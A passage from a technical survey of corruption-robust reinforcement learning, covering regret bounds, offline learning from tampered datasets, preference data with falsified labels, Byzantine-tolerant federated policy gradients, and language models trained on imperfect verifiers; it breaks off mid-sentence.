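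√T + (1 + C_P)(C_P + C_R).

If the transitions are uncorrupted, the regret bound is √T + C_R. Corrupted transitions can prevent the algorithm from finishing an epoch on schedule, in which case it restarts the epoch.

The method does not require C as an input, but it is impractical because it keeps track of every policy, and the small lock above has about 3 × 10⁷⁹ of them. It is hard to classify as model-based or model-free, since it simulates policies by piecing together recorded transitions instead of estimating their probabilities.

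### Adding C without knowing it

Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, obtained regret of order √T + C with an efficient algorithm that is not given C. According to *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, this order is the best possible when the comparison is with the true environment. The C term is unavoidable because if, for example, every reward in the first C episodes is recorded as 0, the learner cannot tell good actions from bad ones during those episodes.

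Their master algorithm, COBE, chooses at random in each episode among several base learners. Base learner i is designed for C up to 2^i, and the smallest active index is k. COBE chooses each learner with i > k with probability 2^(k−i−1), and learner k otherwise. Ignoring factors of S, A and H, a run of a million episodes uses k = 10, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024 is about √T and a smaller k would not improve the order of the bound.

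Suppose the true value of C is 8,000. The learner for 2¹³ = 8,192 plays in one episode out of 16, so it meets only about 500 units of corruption and needs a bonus for about 512. This keeps the regret from the tolerant learners low. The master compares the learners' total rewards after dividing each by that learner's share of episodes. If learner k falls behind a more tolerant one by more than chance and their regret bounds allow, C must exceed 2^k. The master then drops learner k and starts again with k + 1. It may drop learners 10, 11 and 12, but very probably not 13. As long as no learner falls that far behind, the less tolerant learners are collecting nearly as much reward as the tolerant one, so their wrong assumption adds little regret.

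When the base learner is a robust version of UCBVI, the method is model-based and its regret is at most of order √(SAT) + S²A + SA·C, again omitting logarithmic factors and powers of H.

Wei and colleagues also replace √T with 1/Δ when that is smaller, where Δ is the gap in expected reward between the best and second-best policies. This helps little when Δ is tiny, which is common because two policies that differ only in a rarely visited state have almost the same value. For a million episodes and a failure probability of 5%, the bound also contains a term of at least 5.4 million, even though regret cannot exceed one million because the reward is at most 1 per episode.

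### An adversary who sees the action first

COBE's random choice helps only if the adversary commits to its corruption before it knows which learner will play. Wei and colleagues assume that it does, and they measure corruption by the largest change to any state-action pair, whether or not the learner tries it. In the two-action example, the adversary falsifies at most 111 records, but it must be ready to record 0 in every episode. C is therefore 600,000 by this measure, and the example is consistent with regret of order √T + C.

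In other papers, the adversary sees the action, and C counts only the records it falsifies. Learners that do not know C then face a worse limit. If a learner has the best possible regret on true data, the attack by Rangi and colleagues described earlier causes regret of order T with C of order √T, which is order C². Chen and colleagues have a second algorithm for this adversary, with regret of order √T + (C_P + C_R)².

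A learner that knows C can avoid the square by accepting more regret on true data. *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits and Markov Decision Processes* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) proves this for learners that approximate action values with a general class of functions instead of a table. These learners fit their values by least squares, which creates another vulnerability.

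Wei and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a single unknown weight. Its true value is 1, so an action with feature x earns x. In the first 100 of a million rounds, the learner chooses between x = 1 and x = −1, and the adversary reverses the sign of every reward. All later rewards are true, but the learner then chooses between x = 0.01 and x = −0.01. Least squares counts each record in proportion to x², so it takes 10,000 of these true records to offset one false one. The estimate stays negative for almost the whole run, and the learner loses about 20,000, although C is only 200 and √T is 1,000. A larger bonus does not help, because it widens the range of plausible weights equally on both sides of the wrong estimate.

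The remedy is to give less weight to records about which the earlier data reveal little. He and colleagues introduced it for linear bandits in 2022. Each record gets the weight

min(1, α/u),

where u measures the uncertainty of the prediction before the record arrives. In the example, u = |x|/√Λ, where Λ is 1 plus the weighted sum of x² so far. Relative to the statistical uncertainty of the fit, a unit of corruption then has an effect of at most α, so α = 1/C limits the total effect to 1. With α = 1/200, the 100 false records have a combined weight of about 0.56 instead of 100. The learner recovers after about 8,300 further rounds, and its total loss is about 370.

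For general function classes, Ye and colleagues measure u by comparing how far functions can differ at the new point with how far they differ on past data. Their regret bound for known C is of order

√(T·H·dim·log 𝒩) + C·dim,

where 𝒩 measures the size of the function class and dim, its eluder dimension, limits how often a new record can be poorly predictable from earlier ones. For a table, dim is about HSA. A user who does not know C can enter √T, which covers every C up to √T without changing how the bound grows with T.

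This method is model-free because the regressions produce action values directly. It is efficient whenever the learner can solve the weighted regressions efficiently. But it stores all its data and refits them, whereas Q-learning changes one table entry per record.

The table leaves out logarithms and factors of S, A, H and dim. C stands for each paper's own measure of corruption.

| Method | Order of regret | Model-free | Efficient | Must know C |
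|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI with a larger bonus (Lykouris and colleagues) | √T + c̄ | No | Yes | An upper limit c̄ |
| Supervised copies of UCBVI (Lykouris and colleagues) | C√T + C² | No | Yes | No |
| Policies as bandit arms (Chen and colleagues) | √T + (1 + C_P)(C_P + C_R) | Borderline | No | No |
| COBE with UCBVI (Wei and colleagues) | √T + C | No | Yes | No |
| Weighted regression (Ye and colleagues) | √T + C | Yes | If the regressions are | Yes |

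### What a given amount of corruption costs

Over a million episodes, √T is 1,000. A corruption of 1,000 units raises √T + C from 1,000 to 2,000, which leaves its order unchanged. If a constant fraction ε of the data is false, however, C grows in proportion to T. At ε = 0.01, the earlier conversion C ≈ εT gives 10,000, so the bound is 11,000, or 0.011 per episode. With a hundred times as many episodes, the bound is still 0.0101 per episode, and it approaches ε rather than zero as T grows.

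This limit corresponds to the corruption term in the bounds for value estimates. A user who picks one of the learner's T policies at random has an expected loss equal to the regret divided by T, which here is about 1/√T + ε. The reward term of batched Q-learning is of order √ε instead of ε, mainly because that algorithm, unlike the regret bounds, does not assume a known range for rewards.

The horizon has a similar effect in both settings. Wei and colleagues measure corruption on a scale where falsifying all the rewards of an episode counts as at most 1 unit, while falsifying its transitions can count as about H. If the reward at each step can be as large as 1, a corrupted fraction ε then corresponds to a loss of order εH for rewards and εH² for transitions. These match the earlier terms ε/(1−γ) and ε/(1−γ)², although the regret bounds as written omit further powers of H.

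The number of state-action pairs changes the conversion much more. With 4,000 pairs and a million episodes, √(SAT) is about 63,000 and SA·C is 4,000·C. Under this bound, the harmless amount of corruption is therefore about 16 units, where the two terms are equal, rather than 1,000. At ε = 0.01 the corruption term would be 40 per episode, although no policy can lose more than 1. Batched Q-learning avoids such a factor in its corruption term only because the adversary in that setting cannot concentrate the false records on one pair.

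A regret bound also depends on its benchmark. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* cites a result of order √T + C_P for regret measured in the corrupted environment, so false rewards add nothing to the bound. That benchmark suits rewards that really change over time, but it is of little use when the rewards are forged, because the learner is then compared with the policy that earns the most forged reward.

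### The missing result for Q-learning

Jin, Allen-Zhu and colleagues showed in 2018 that Q-learning with an optimistic bonus has regret of order √(SAT) on uncorrupted data, up to powers of H. A brief search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no regret bound for a version of this algorithm under corruption. The asynchronous algorithms of Maity and Mitra do not provide one, because they assume a behaviour policy that already gives every action a positive probability in every state.

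*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) instead improves the policy directly. Its regret under corruption is at most of order U + √(UC), plus smaller terms, where U = H²S⁴A·log²T/Δ_min and Δ_min is the smallest action gap. For the lock with 12 states, U is about two billion divided by Δ_min, which is far too large for the bound to be informative over a million episodes.

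A regret bound for optimistic Q-learning with known C looks attainable. In the 2018 algorithm, each of the N records used to estimate an entry has weight at most 2H/N. If the learner clips rewards to their known range, a false target is off by at most about H, so C false records shift the entry by at most about 2CH²/N. Adding this amount to the bonus should keep the estimates optimistic, and the extra regret from corruption should be similar to UCBVI's but with more factors of H. COBE works with any base learner that has a suitable regret bound for known C, so it could then remove the need to know C. This is only a sketch, and a proof would have to show that the larger bonuses do not grow too much as Q-learning propagates them backward through the episode.

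## Learning from a fixed dataset that has been tampered with

An offline learner must choose a policy from a fixed dataset, such as treatment records or logs of human driving. Unlike a learner that explores, it cannot try actions itself to check whether their records are false. It also has to cope with missing records, because it cannot judge actions that rarely appear in the dataset.

### Linear decision processes and coverage

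Most of the theory assumes a linear Markov decision process. A known list of d features φ(s,a), of length at most 1, describes each state-action pair, and

R(s,a) = φ(s,a)·θ and P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·μ(s′)

for some unknown θ and μ. Episodes last H steps, and mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. The average of any function of the next state is then also a weighted sum of the features. The Bellman operator therefore never produces a function that the learner cannot represent, which removes the projection that destabilised Q-learning with features. A table is the special case in which every state-action pair has its own feature, so d is the number of pairs.

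Coverage describes how well the data represent the features. Under uniform coverage, the average of φφᵀ over the uncorrupted data has a smallest eigenvalue ξ above 0. For a table, ξ is the share of records from the least-recorded state-action pair, like λ_min on a trajectory. In general, ξ is at most 1/d.

### Regression from the last step backwards

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let an adversary inspect N records of the form (s, a, r, s′) and replace any εN of them, including their states and actions. This is strong contamination. Their algorithm, robust least-squares value iteration, works backwards from the end of the episode:

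1. Split the records at random into H parts, one for each step, and set the value after the last step to 0.
2. For step h, compute the target r + V(s′) for every record in part h, where V is the value estimate for step h+1.
3. Fit the targets as a weighted sum of the features, using a regression method that tolerates outliers.
4. Subtract a penalty Γ(s,a) from the fitted value, and clip the result to the range from 0 to H−h+1.
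5. Choose the action with the largest result in each state. That result is the value estimate for step h.

The method is model-free because it never estimates transition probabilities. The random split makes V independent of the records used in the next regression, much as the frozen table did in batched Q-learning.

Under uniform coverage the penalty can be 0. If reward noise is sub-Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most the order of

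(σ+H)·√(H³·poly(d)/N)/ξ + (σ+H)·H²·ε/ξ,

where poly(d) is some power of d. The proof takes for granted a regression method whose error is proportional to ε. The limits for estimating a single mean show that this is slightly too optimistic for general sub-Gaussian noise, by a factor of √log(1/ε), or about 2 at ε = 0.01.

The horizon makes the corruption term very large. With H = 10, d = 10, σ = 1 and the best possible coverage, ξ = 0.1, the term is 110 at ε = 0.01, although no policy can earn more than 10 on average. The term drops to 1 only when about one record in 11,000 is false.

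### Why the error grows with the dimension

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below the order of dHε with probability above 3/4, whatever distribution the data come from and even if the adversary falsifies only rewards.

A simplified version of their argument has one state and 100 actions, so d = 100, and ε = 0.001. The least-recorded action, call it the rare action, accounts for at most 1% of the records. Consider two environments:

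- In the first, one well-recorded action pays 1 with probability 0.05, and all others pay 0.
- In the second, the rare action also pays 1, with probability 0.1.

In the second environment, the adversary changes every 1 recorded for the rare action to 0. This affects about 10% of 1% of the records, or 0.1%, which is all the adversary is allowed to change. The datasets from the two environments then look the same, and any policy loses at least 0.025 per step in one of the environments, or dHε/4 in total. The theorem's bound is probabilistic because the number of rewards to hide varies randomly.

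The lower bound for Q-learning, σ√ε/(1−γ), has no such dimension factor because a coin flip decides which records are false in that setting. In the example, a Huber adversary could hide only one in a thousand of the rare action's rewards, which would lower the action's mean reward from 0.1 to 0.0999. The synchronous algorithm of 2024 avoids the factor even under strong contamination because the limit ε applies to each pair's records separately. With a fixed dataset, a strong adversary can concentrate on the pair with the fewest records, as in the earlier attack on batched Q-learning, and raise that pair's share of false records from ε to at least dε.

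Methods from classical robust statistics can estimate the mean of a d-dimensional distribution with an error that does not grow with d. A reinforcement learning dataset, however, can contain up to d separate estimation problems, and the adversary can concentrate all of its corruption on one of them. Once d reaches 1/ε, no useful worst-case guarantee remains.

### When the data cover only some policies

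Uniform coverage is rare in practice. Doctors, for example, don't give treatments they consider harmful just to complete a dataset. A weaker condition concerns only how well the data cover the state-action pairs that one particular policy visits. In the tabular setting, the relative condition number κ is the largest ratio, over all pairs, of the policy's share of visits to the pair's share of the data. If a policy spends 20% of its steps on a pair that supplies 2% of the records, κ is at least 10.

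The learner now needs the penalty in step 4, which it subtracts from the estimated value of poorly known actions. This principle is called pessimism, and it is the opposite of the bonus an exploring learner adds. In the tabular case, the part of the penalty due to corruption is about H√(ε/p) for a state-action pair that makes up a fraction p of the records. The general formula also adds ε to the measured coverage in every direction, because false records can make a direction with little real data look well covered.

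With this penalty, Zhang and colleagues bound the corruption term by the order of

((σ+H)·H + H²√d)·√(dκε).

The bound applies to the loss relative to any policy with finite κ, not just the optimal one. Given enough data, the learner therefore does nearly as well as the best policy that the dataset covers, up to the corruption term. Under weaker coverage, this term scales with √ε instead of ε. An earlier penalty, which Lykouris and colleagues used for exploring learners, is Hε/p in the tabular case and is smaller when p exceeds ε. In a simulation with three features, this earlier penalty closely matched the worst possible damage when coverage was good but grew rapidly as coverage deteriorated. Neither penalty is tight in all cases, so it may be possible to improve on √ε.

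The penalty also requires an upper bound on ε. Under uniform coverage, the algorithm doesn't need this bound if the regression method doesn't. Zhang and colleagues prove that, without full coverage, no method can both do well on clean data and withstand an unknown amount of corruption.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 records show a first action that always gave reward 1, and the other 9,900 show a second action that gave 0.5 on average. If the data are clean, the first action is best. If ε = 0.01, the adversary may have rewritten all 100 records of the first action, and its true reward may always be 0. A learner whose loss vanishes on clean data must choose the first action, so it loses 0.5 if those records were corrupted, even though the dataset covers the better action almost perfectly. A learner that assumes ε = 0.01 applies a penalty of about 1 to the first action and 0.1 to the second. It therefore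 chooses the second action and loses 0.5 if the data were clean.

COBE, the method from the previous section that works without knowing the amount of corruption, avoids this dilemma because it can test its assumptions on new episodes. In the example, a learner that can explore would try the first action again.

### Nonlinear values and sparse features

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to values that are not weighted sums of features. It assumes a limit on the total corruption ζ, the sum of the changes to the Bellman operator over n episodes. The adversary acts during data collection and can change the transitions themselves, not just the record of them.

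The algorithm adapts the weighted regressions of the previous section, which give less weight to records that the other data predict poorly. An exploring learner can fix each weight when the record arrives. Offline, all the weights depend on one another, so the algorithm starts with equal weights and recomputes them until none changes by more than a factor of two. Ye and colleagues prove that this approximation is good enough. For linear processes their bound has the order

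H·d^(3/2)/√n + dζ/n,

and they prove a matching lower bound for the second term. Their episodes pay at most 1 in total. If each false reward is off by at most 1/H, a corrupted fraction ε uses a budget of about εn and costs dε, the same share of the total reward as in the lower bound of dHε.

The abstract states this result for data that cover a single good policy, but the simple form with d requires data that explore every direction. The more general form measures coverage along the optimal policy, but its coverage coefficient contains the regression weights, and the proof removes them only when the data explore every direction. The theory also requires knowing ζ. Users who don't know it can choose weights that handle corruption up to about √n.

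Any bound that grows with a power of d, the number of features, is useless when d exceeds the number of records. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, assume that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, and that the learner does not know which ones. This is consistent with the dimension-dependent lower bound, because in the tabular case each state-action pair has its own transition probabilities, so s = d and sparsity does not help.

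Under uniform coverage, robust value iteration can exploit sparsity, with a corruption term of order H³s√ε/ξ. If the data cover only the optimal policy, its guarantee fails even without corruption. The penalty must be valid for every state-action pair, and since the learner does not know which features are relevant, it has to assume the worst set of features for each pair. In the published example, this only doubles the square of the penalty, but a worse example is easy to construct. If every state has its own irrelevant feature, each of these features is rare in the data, and accounting for all of them brings back the dependence on d.

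Tran and colleagues therefore turn to an actor-critic method, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Because the policy is fixed during each evaluation, the estimate has to be pessimistic only about the policy's total value from the starting state. The corruption term becomes H³√(κsε), but the regression needed to achieve it is computationally intractable. A faster regression gives H³√(κs)·ε^(1/4), though the evaluation step still has no known polynomial-time solution. For H = 10, s = 5 and data from the optimal policy itself (κ = 1), the first term is smaller than the largest possible reward only when ε is below 2 × 10⁻⁵, and the second only when ε is below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

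The table omits constants and logarithms.

| Method | Coverage | Corruption term | Amount of corruption known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust value iteration (Zhang and colleagues) | Uniform | (σ+H)·H²ε/ξ | Not necessarily |
| Robust value iteration with a penalty (Zhang and colleagues) | One policy | ((σ+H)·H + H²√d)·√(dκε) | Yes |
| Weighted regression, linear case (Ye and colleagues) | Uniform | dζ/n | Yes |
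| Sparse actor-critic (Tran and colleagues) | One policy | H³√(κsε) | Yes |

### Tests on simulated robots

These theorems do not apply directly to the neural networks that practical methods use. Ye and colleagues added a version of their weights to MSG, an existing method that trains ten Q-networks and penalizes actions on which they disagree. They corrupted rewards or transitions, at random or adversarially, in datasets for three simulated robots. The average score over the 12 combinations of robot and corruption rose from 1,084 to 2,213. Two thirds of that gain came from one robot, Halfcheetah, where the results of plain MSG varied widely between runs. The gain on Hopper was 29%.

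Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, found that some methods withstand corrupted data better than others, even without an added defence. They added noise of one standard deviation to the states, actions, rewards or next states in 30% of the records. On Hopper, MSG and another pessimistic method deteriorated badly. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) held up well against noise in the states, actions and rewards, but not in the next states.

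IQL never evaluates actions that are absent from the data. It fits Q(s,a) to the targets r + γV(s′), and fits V(s) to an average of the recorded actions' values, weighted towards the higher ones. Its policy then imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β·(Q(s,a) − V(s))), where β is a hyperparameter. Experiments that removed parts of the method indicated that this imitation step contributed most to its robustness. Imitation without values lost only 0.4% of its performance on average, but it performs worse to begin with because it ignores future rewards.

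A theorem supports this explanation only in part. It bounds the difference between the policies that IQL learns from clean and corrupted data by imitation errors plus

2R_max/(1−γ)² · √(Mζ/N),

where R_max limits the rewards, M measures coverage and ζ is the total corruption over N records. The analysis assumes that the learner has already found the optimal value function, although false next states do their damage precisely while it is learning values. At γ = 0.99 and M = 1, the term is below the largest possible value only if ζ/N is under 0.000025.

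Robust IQL makes three changes to IQL. It rescales all state measurements to a common scale, which helped against every kind of noise. It fits Q with the Huber loss instead of the squared error. The Huber loss grows only linearly for large errors, so an extreme target affects the fit no more than a moderately large one. Yang and colleagues chose this loss because false next states produced heavy-tailed targets, while false rewards barely changed the targets' distribution. Finally, it takes a low quantile of several Q-estimates instead of the usual minimum of two, which proved unstable when next states were false.

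Their corruption tests are now a common benchmark. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* uses the same set-up for learners that continue training on live data. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that both IQL and Robust IQL still lose much of their performance when observations are corrupted or several kinds of corruption occur together. Both methods improved when training favoured solutions whose error stays low under small changes to the network's weights.

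### Preferences with falsified labels

Sometimes the dataset contains no rewards at all, only human judgements about which of two trajectories is better. The usual model assumes that a rater prefers the first with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(difference in total reward))).

A trajectory that is better by 2 wins the comparison 88% of the time. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) allows an attacker to inspect all the comparisons and alter a fraction ε of them, both labels and trajectories. The paper calls this Huber contamination, but it is strong contamination by this report's definitions.

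Because trajectories as well as comparisons may be false, the method first removes extreme trajectories. It then estimates the reward weights by trimmed maximum likelihood, which fits the weights, keeps the fraction 1−ε of comparisons that fit best, and repeats. This inevitably discards some honest judgements, since 12% of honest raters choose the worse trajectory in the example. Finally, the method forms a set of plausible rewards around the estimate and looks for a policy that does well under all of them, using a robust offline learner such as the one by Zhang and colleagues.

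The loss depends on coverage. Here m measures how close preferences can get to certainty, and ν is a different coverage ratio for a single policy.

| Coverage | Order of the corruption term |
|---|---|
| Uniform | (H³ + √(Hd))·ε^(1−o(1))/ξ |
| Relative condition number κ | H²dm√(κε) + H^(5/4)·d^(3/4)·(κε)^(1/4) |
| Coverage ratio ν | νmH²d^(3/2)·√ε |

The exponent in the first row stands for ε·exp(√log(1/ε)), which is 0.086 at ε = 0.01, only slightly better than √ε = 0.1. The advantage is noticeable only at much smaller ε. The factor m can be very large because, when raters almost always agree, a tiny change in their choices corresponds to a large change in reward. If total rewards can differ by 10, m is about 22,000.

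The second row has a fourth root because the method has to use inaccurate policy values to estimate how those values change with the reward weights. It also calls the robust learner about H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ times, which is 3 × 10¹² for H = d = 10 and ε = 0.01. The third bound comes from a new robust learner that directly provides how the values change with the weights and is called far fewer times.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, study n agents with separate interests, so each comparison has one label per agent. They measure failure by the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. The data must cover the differences between compared trajectories as well as the states and actions, because a feature that both trajectories always share never affects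 a preference.

With uniform coverage, the corruption term in the Nash gap is of order Hn·ε^(1−o(1))·(1/ξ_R + 1/ξ_P), where ξ_R and ξ_P measure the coverage of differences and of individual steps. A weaker condition requires the data to cover one equilibrium and every policy combination in which one agent deviates from it, because what an agent could gain by deviating can't be estimated from data on the equilibrium alone. Under this weaker condition, the bound grows as n√ε, with further factors for the horizon, the dimension and coverage.

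Both results require intractable computation. Nika and colleagues keep the √ε rate with a quasi-polynomial-time algorithm by accepting a coarse correlated equilibrium instead. In such an equilibrium, a shared random signal coordinates the agents, and none can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it.

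## Policy gradients, and language models trained on faulty rewards

A policy-gradient method repeatedly changes the parameters θ of a policy in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. Robot controllers and language models often learn this way, because the method suits any policy whose action probabilities vary smoothly with θ. The learner runs the current policy for a batch of trajectories and estimates the direction as

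average over the batch of (total reward) · ∇ log(probability of the actions taken),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. The transition probabilities do not depend on θ and drop out, so the method is model-free.

Suppose a policy chooses once between left, which gives a reward of 1, and right, which gives 0. It picks left with probability 1/(1+e^(−θ)). At θ = 0, the derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right, so a batch of 50 left and 50 right choices gives a gradient estimate of 0.25. If an adversary changes one of the rewards for left to −1,000, the estimate drops to −4.76. A step of size 1 then lowers the probability of left from 50% to 0.9%. The true gradient there is only 0.0085, so returning to 50% takes more than 120 further steps, even if every later gradient is exact.

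Robust Q-learning reduces the effect of a corrupted record by combining it with a long history of rewards. A policy-gradient learner cannot reuse old data as easily, because the average it needs to estimate changes with the policy, so it has to protect each new batch from corruption separately.

### Natural policy gradient under bounded corruption

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, let an adversary watch every step and replace rewards and next states at will in up to a fraction ε of all episodes. This is strong contamination with whole episodes as the unit. They study natural policy gradient, which fits action values before each update. Action probabilities are proportional to exp(φ(s,a)·θ), where φ(s,a) is a list of features, and each iteration works as follows:

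1. Run M episodes from a chosen distribution of starting pairs. Each yields one state-action pair and a noisy estimate of its value under the current policy.
2. Fit these estimates as a weighted sum of the features, with weights w of length at most W.
3. Add a multiple of w to θ, which makes actions with high fitted values more likely.

The theory assumes that a weighted sum of the features can reproduce the action values of every policy, and that the starting distribution covers the states an optimal policy visits. A relative condition number κ, like the one for fixed datasets, measures this coverage.

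If false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this algorithm needs no defence and no knowledge of ε. With A actions and enough episodes, its expected loss is at most of order

W·√(Aκε/(1−γ)³).

For two actions, κ = 1, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and W = 10, the bound is 45, although no policy can lose more than 10. The bound becomes informative when ε is below 0.0005.

The rate is √ε because changing a fraction ε of bounded targets changes the average squared error of the fit by an amount of order ε, and the policy's loss is proportional to the square root of that error. The guarantee is for a policy picked at random from all iterations, so an adversary gains nothing by saving its corruption for the end, as it could against batched Q-learning.

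### Filtering out false episodes

A single enormous reward can still ruin the fit in step 2. Filtered policy gradient therefore replaces ordinary least squares with SEVER, a robust regression method that Diakonikolas and colleagues published in 2019:

1. Fit the weights to the remaining records.
2. For each record, compute the gradient of its squared error, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most. A record's outlier score is the square of its gradient's component in that direction.
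4. Stop if the average score is below a threshold. Otherwise draw a random cut-off between 0 and the largest score, remove every record that reaches it, and start again.

Suppose 99 true records have a target of 1, one false record has a target of −999, and the only feature always equals 1. Least squares gives a weight of −9. The outlier scores are 400 for each true record and about 3.9 million for the false one. The random cut-off always removes the false record and has a 0.01% probability of removing the true ones. The next fit gives a weight of 1, and the scores drop to 0.

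With this filter, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for rewards of any size, again without using ε as an input:

√(Aκ(W² + σW)/(1−γ)⁴) · ε^(1/4).

In the previous example with σ = 1, this is about 470 at ε = 0.01, and it drops below 10 only when ε is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. ε must also stay below an unspecified constant. If the learner has no suitable starting distribution and must explore, the proven bound for bounded corruption and known ε is of order d²ε^(1/7), where d is the number of features. With ten features, d²ε^(1/7) falls below 10 only when ε is under 10⁻⁷.

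Robust Q-learning has a corruption term of order √ε, which is much smaller than ε^(1/4), because it avoids the regression. SEVER ensures that the average gradient of the squared error is within order √ε of the true one, but the fitted weights may still be far from the best ones if the error surface is nearly flat between them. A slope of √ε over a distance of up to 2W allows an excess squared error of order √ε, and the square root of that is ε^(1/4). A Q-table has a separate mean reward for each state-action pair, so the estimation error remains of order √ε.

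Uniform coverage would restore the better exponent. If the average of φφᵀ has smallest eigenvalue ω > 0, the error surface curves upward in every direction, and the same slope allows an excess squared error of only ε/ω. The policy's loss would then be of order √(ε/ω). But 1/ω is at least d, the number of features, and Zhang and colleagues wanted a bound that does not grow with d.

They also prove that no method can guarantee a loss below ε/(2(1−γ)) with probability above 3/4, and they leave open the gap between ε and ε^(1/4). The earlier lower bounds narrow this gap. Because uncorrupted rewards here need only have finite variance, a strong adversary can hide the rare large ones, which makes a loss of order σ√ε unavoidable. A better method could therefore improve the exponent from 1/4 to at most 1/2.

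The experiments used neural networks, which the proofs do not cover. Zhang and colleagues built the filter into trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a practical relative of natural policy gradient, and trained it on six simulated robots. In 1% of the episodes, the attack reversed the sign of the rewards and multiplied them by a factor of up to 64, chosen to do the most harm to each algorithm. Plain TRPO failed completely in all six environments, while the filtered version performed as well as TRPO trained on uncorrupted data. With a factor of 100, the simulated Half-Cheetah trained with plain TRPO learned to run backwards.

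If the false episodes are spread evenly, the average reward keeps its sign until the factor exceeds 99, so the failures at a factor of 64 are probably due largely to increased noise. On the hardest task, Humanoid, plain TRPO withstood factors of up to 4, and the filter caught a larger share of the false data as the factor grew. The attack was simple and conspicuous, and each experiment had only three repetitions, so the results provide little evidence about subtler attacks.

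### When some machines are hostile

Fan, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, consider K agents, such as hospitals that cannot share patient records. Each agent interacts with its own copy of the same environment. In every round, a trusted server sends out the policy, and each agent returns a gradient estimated from B trajectories. A fraction ε < 1/2 of the agents is hostile and may return any vector.

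The server finds the gradients that are close to more than half of those it received. Among these it picks the one nearest to their mean, discards every gradient too far from it, and averages the rest. "Close" means within 2σ√(V/B), where σ bounds the distance between any single-trajectory estimate and the true gradient, V = 2·log(2K/δ), and δ is a failure probability. If too few gradients remain, the server repeats the procedure with a distance of 2σ, which never excludes an honest agent. A hostile gradient that passes is at most 3σ from the true gradient.

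After T rounds, the mean squared length of the gradient is at most

(starting term)/(T·B^(1/3)) + 8σ²/((1−ε)²KB) + 96ε²σ²V/((1−ε)²B).

The hostile agents cause the last part, which shrinks as B grows, unlike the corruption terms in Q-learning. It shrinks because the same agents remain hostile throughout. In the median of means, buckets had to stay small because the number of false records grew with the data. Here each agent is a bucket, and most buckets contain only true data, so they can grow without limit.

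The constants weaken the result. With 10 agents, 3 of them hostile, and B = 1,000, the last part is about 0.49σ², using the largest δ that the theorem permits. An honest agent working alone would have 0.008σ² in place of the last two parts. The explicit bound therefore does not show that joining such a group helps. Without constants, each agent needs of order

(K^(−2/3) + ε^(4/3)) / η^(5/3)

trajectories to bring the mean squared length down to η. For K = 10 and ε = 0.3, that is 42% of what a lone agent needs, and adding more agents with the same hostile share cannot reduce it below 20%.

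In the experiments, three of ten agents sent random vectors, took random actions or reversed their gradients. On Half-Cheetah, two unfiltered methods did worse with these ten agents than with a single honest agent. The filtered method did about as well on that task as it did with ten honest agents. Attackers who knew the filter and stayed just inside its limits reduced performance only slightly.

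Even on true data, the theorem guarantees only a small gradient, and the policy can still be bad. In the left-right example, the squared gradient is about 0.0001 when the policy picks the worse action 99% of the time. *Global Convergence Guarantees for Federated Policy Gradient Methods with Adversaries* (2024) removes this limitation for a general class of policies. With N agents, f of them hostile, the sample complexity is of order (1 + f²/N)/(Nη²), up to logarithms. Among 100 agents, 10 hostile ones double the number of samples needed, and 30 multiply it by ten.

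*Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence* (2024) needs no trusted server because it combines robust averaging with a protocol that lets honest agents agree on the result. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (2026) reports near-optimal statistical gains from collaboration in Q-learning even when some agents are adversarial.

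### Language models and faulty verifiers

Language models learn mathematics and programming from rewards that a verifier computes. The verifier may compare a final answer with an answer key, run unit tests on a program, or be another language model that acts as a judge. A common training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). As *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes it, GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each response an advantage:

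(reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. No advantage in a group of G responses can exceed √(G−1), which is about 2.6 for G = 8, so a single enormous reward cannot dominate the update as it did in the left-right example. Most verifiers return only 0 or 1, so the risk depends on which responses they score incorrectly.

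The usual error model has two rates. FP is the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong response, and FN is the probability that it rejects a correct one. If errors are otherwise random,

mean recorded reward = FP + J · (true reward), with J = 1 − FP − FN.

Subtracting the group mean removes FP, and J only scales the signal. In the earlier attack on Q-learning, the adversary reversed the order of two actions by choosing different false rewards for each. Random errors cannot reverse the order as long as J is positive. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A rule-based checker had FN = 10.4% and no false positives, while a language model had FP = 33.6% and FN = 16.2%. These rates give J = 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

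Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model each prompt as a bandit whose arms are recurring lines of reasoning. In the simplest version, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at a rate proportional to

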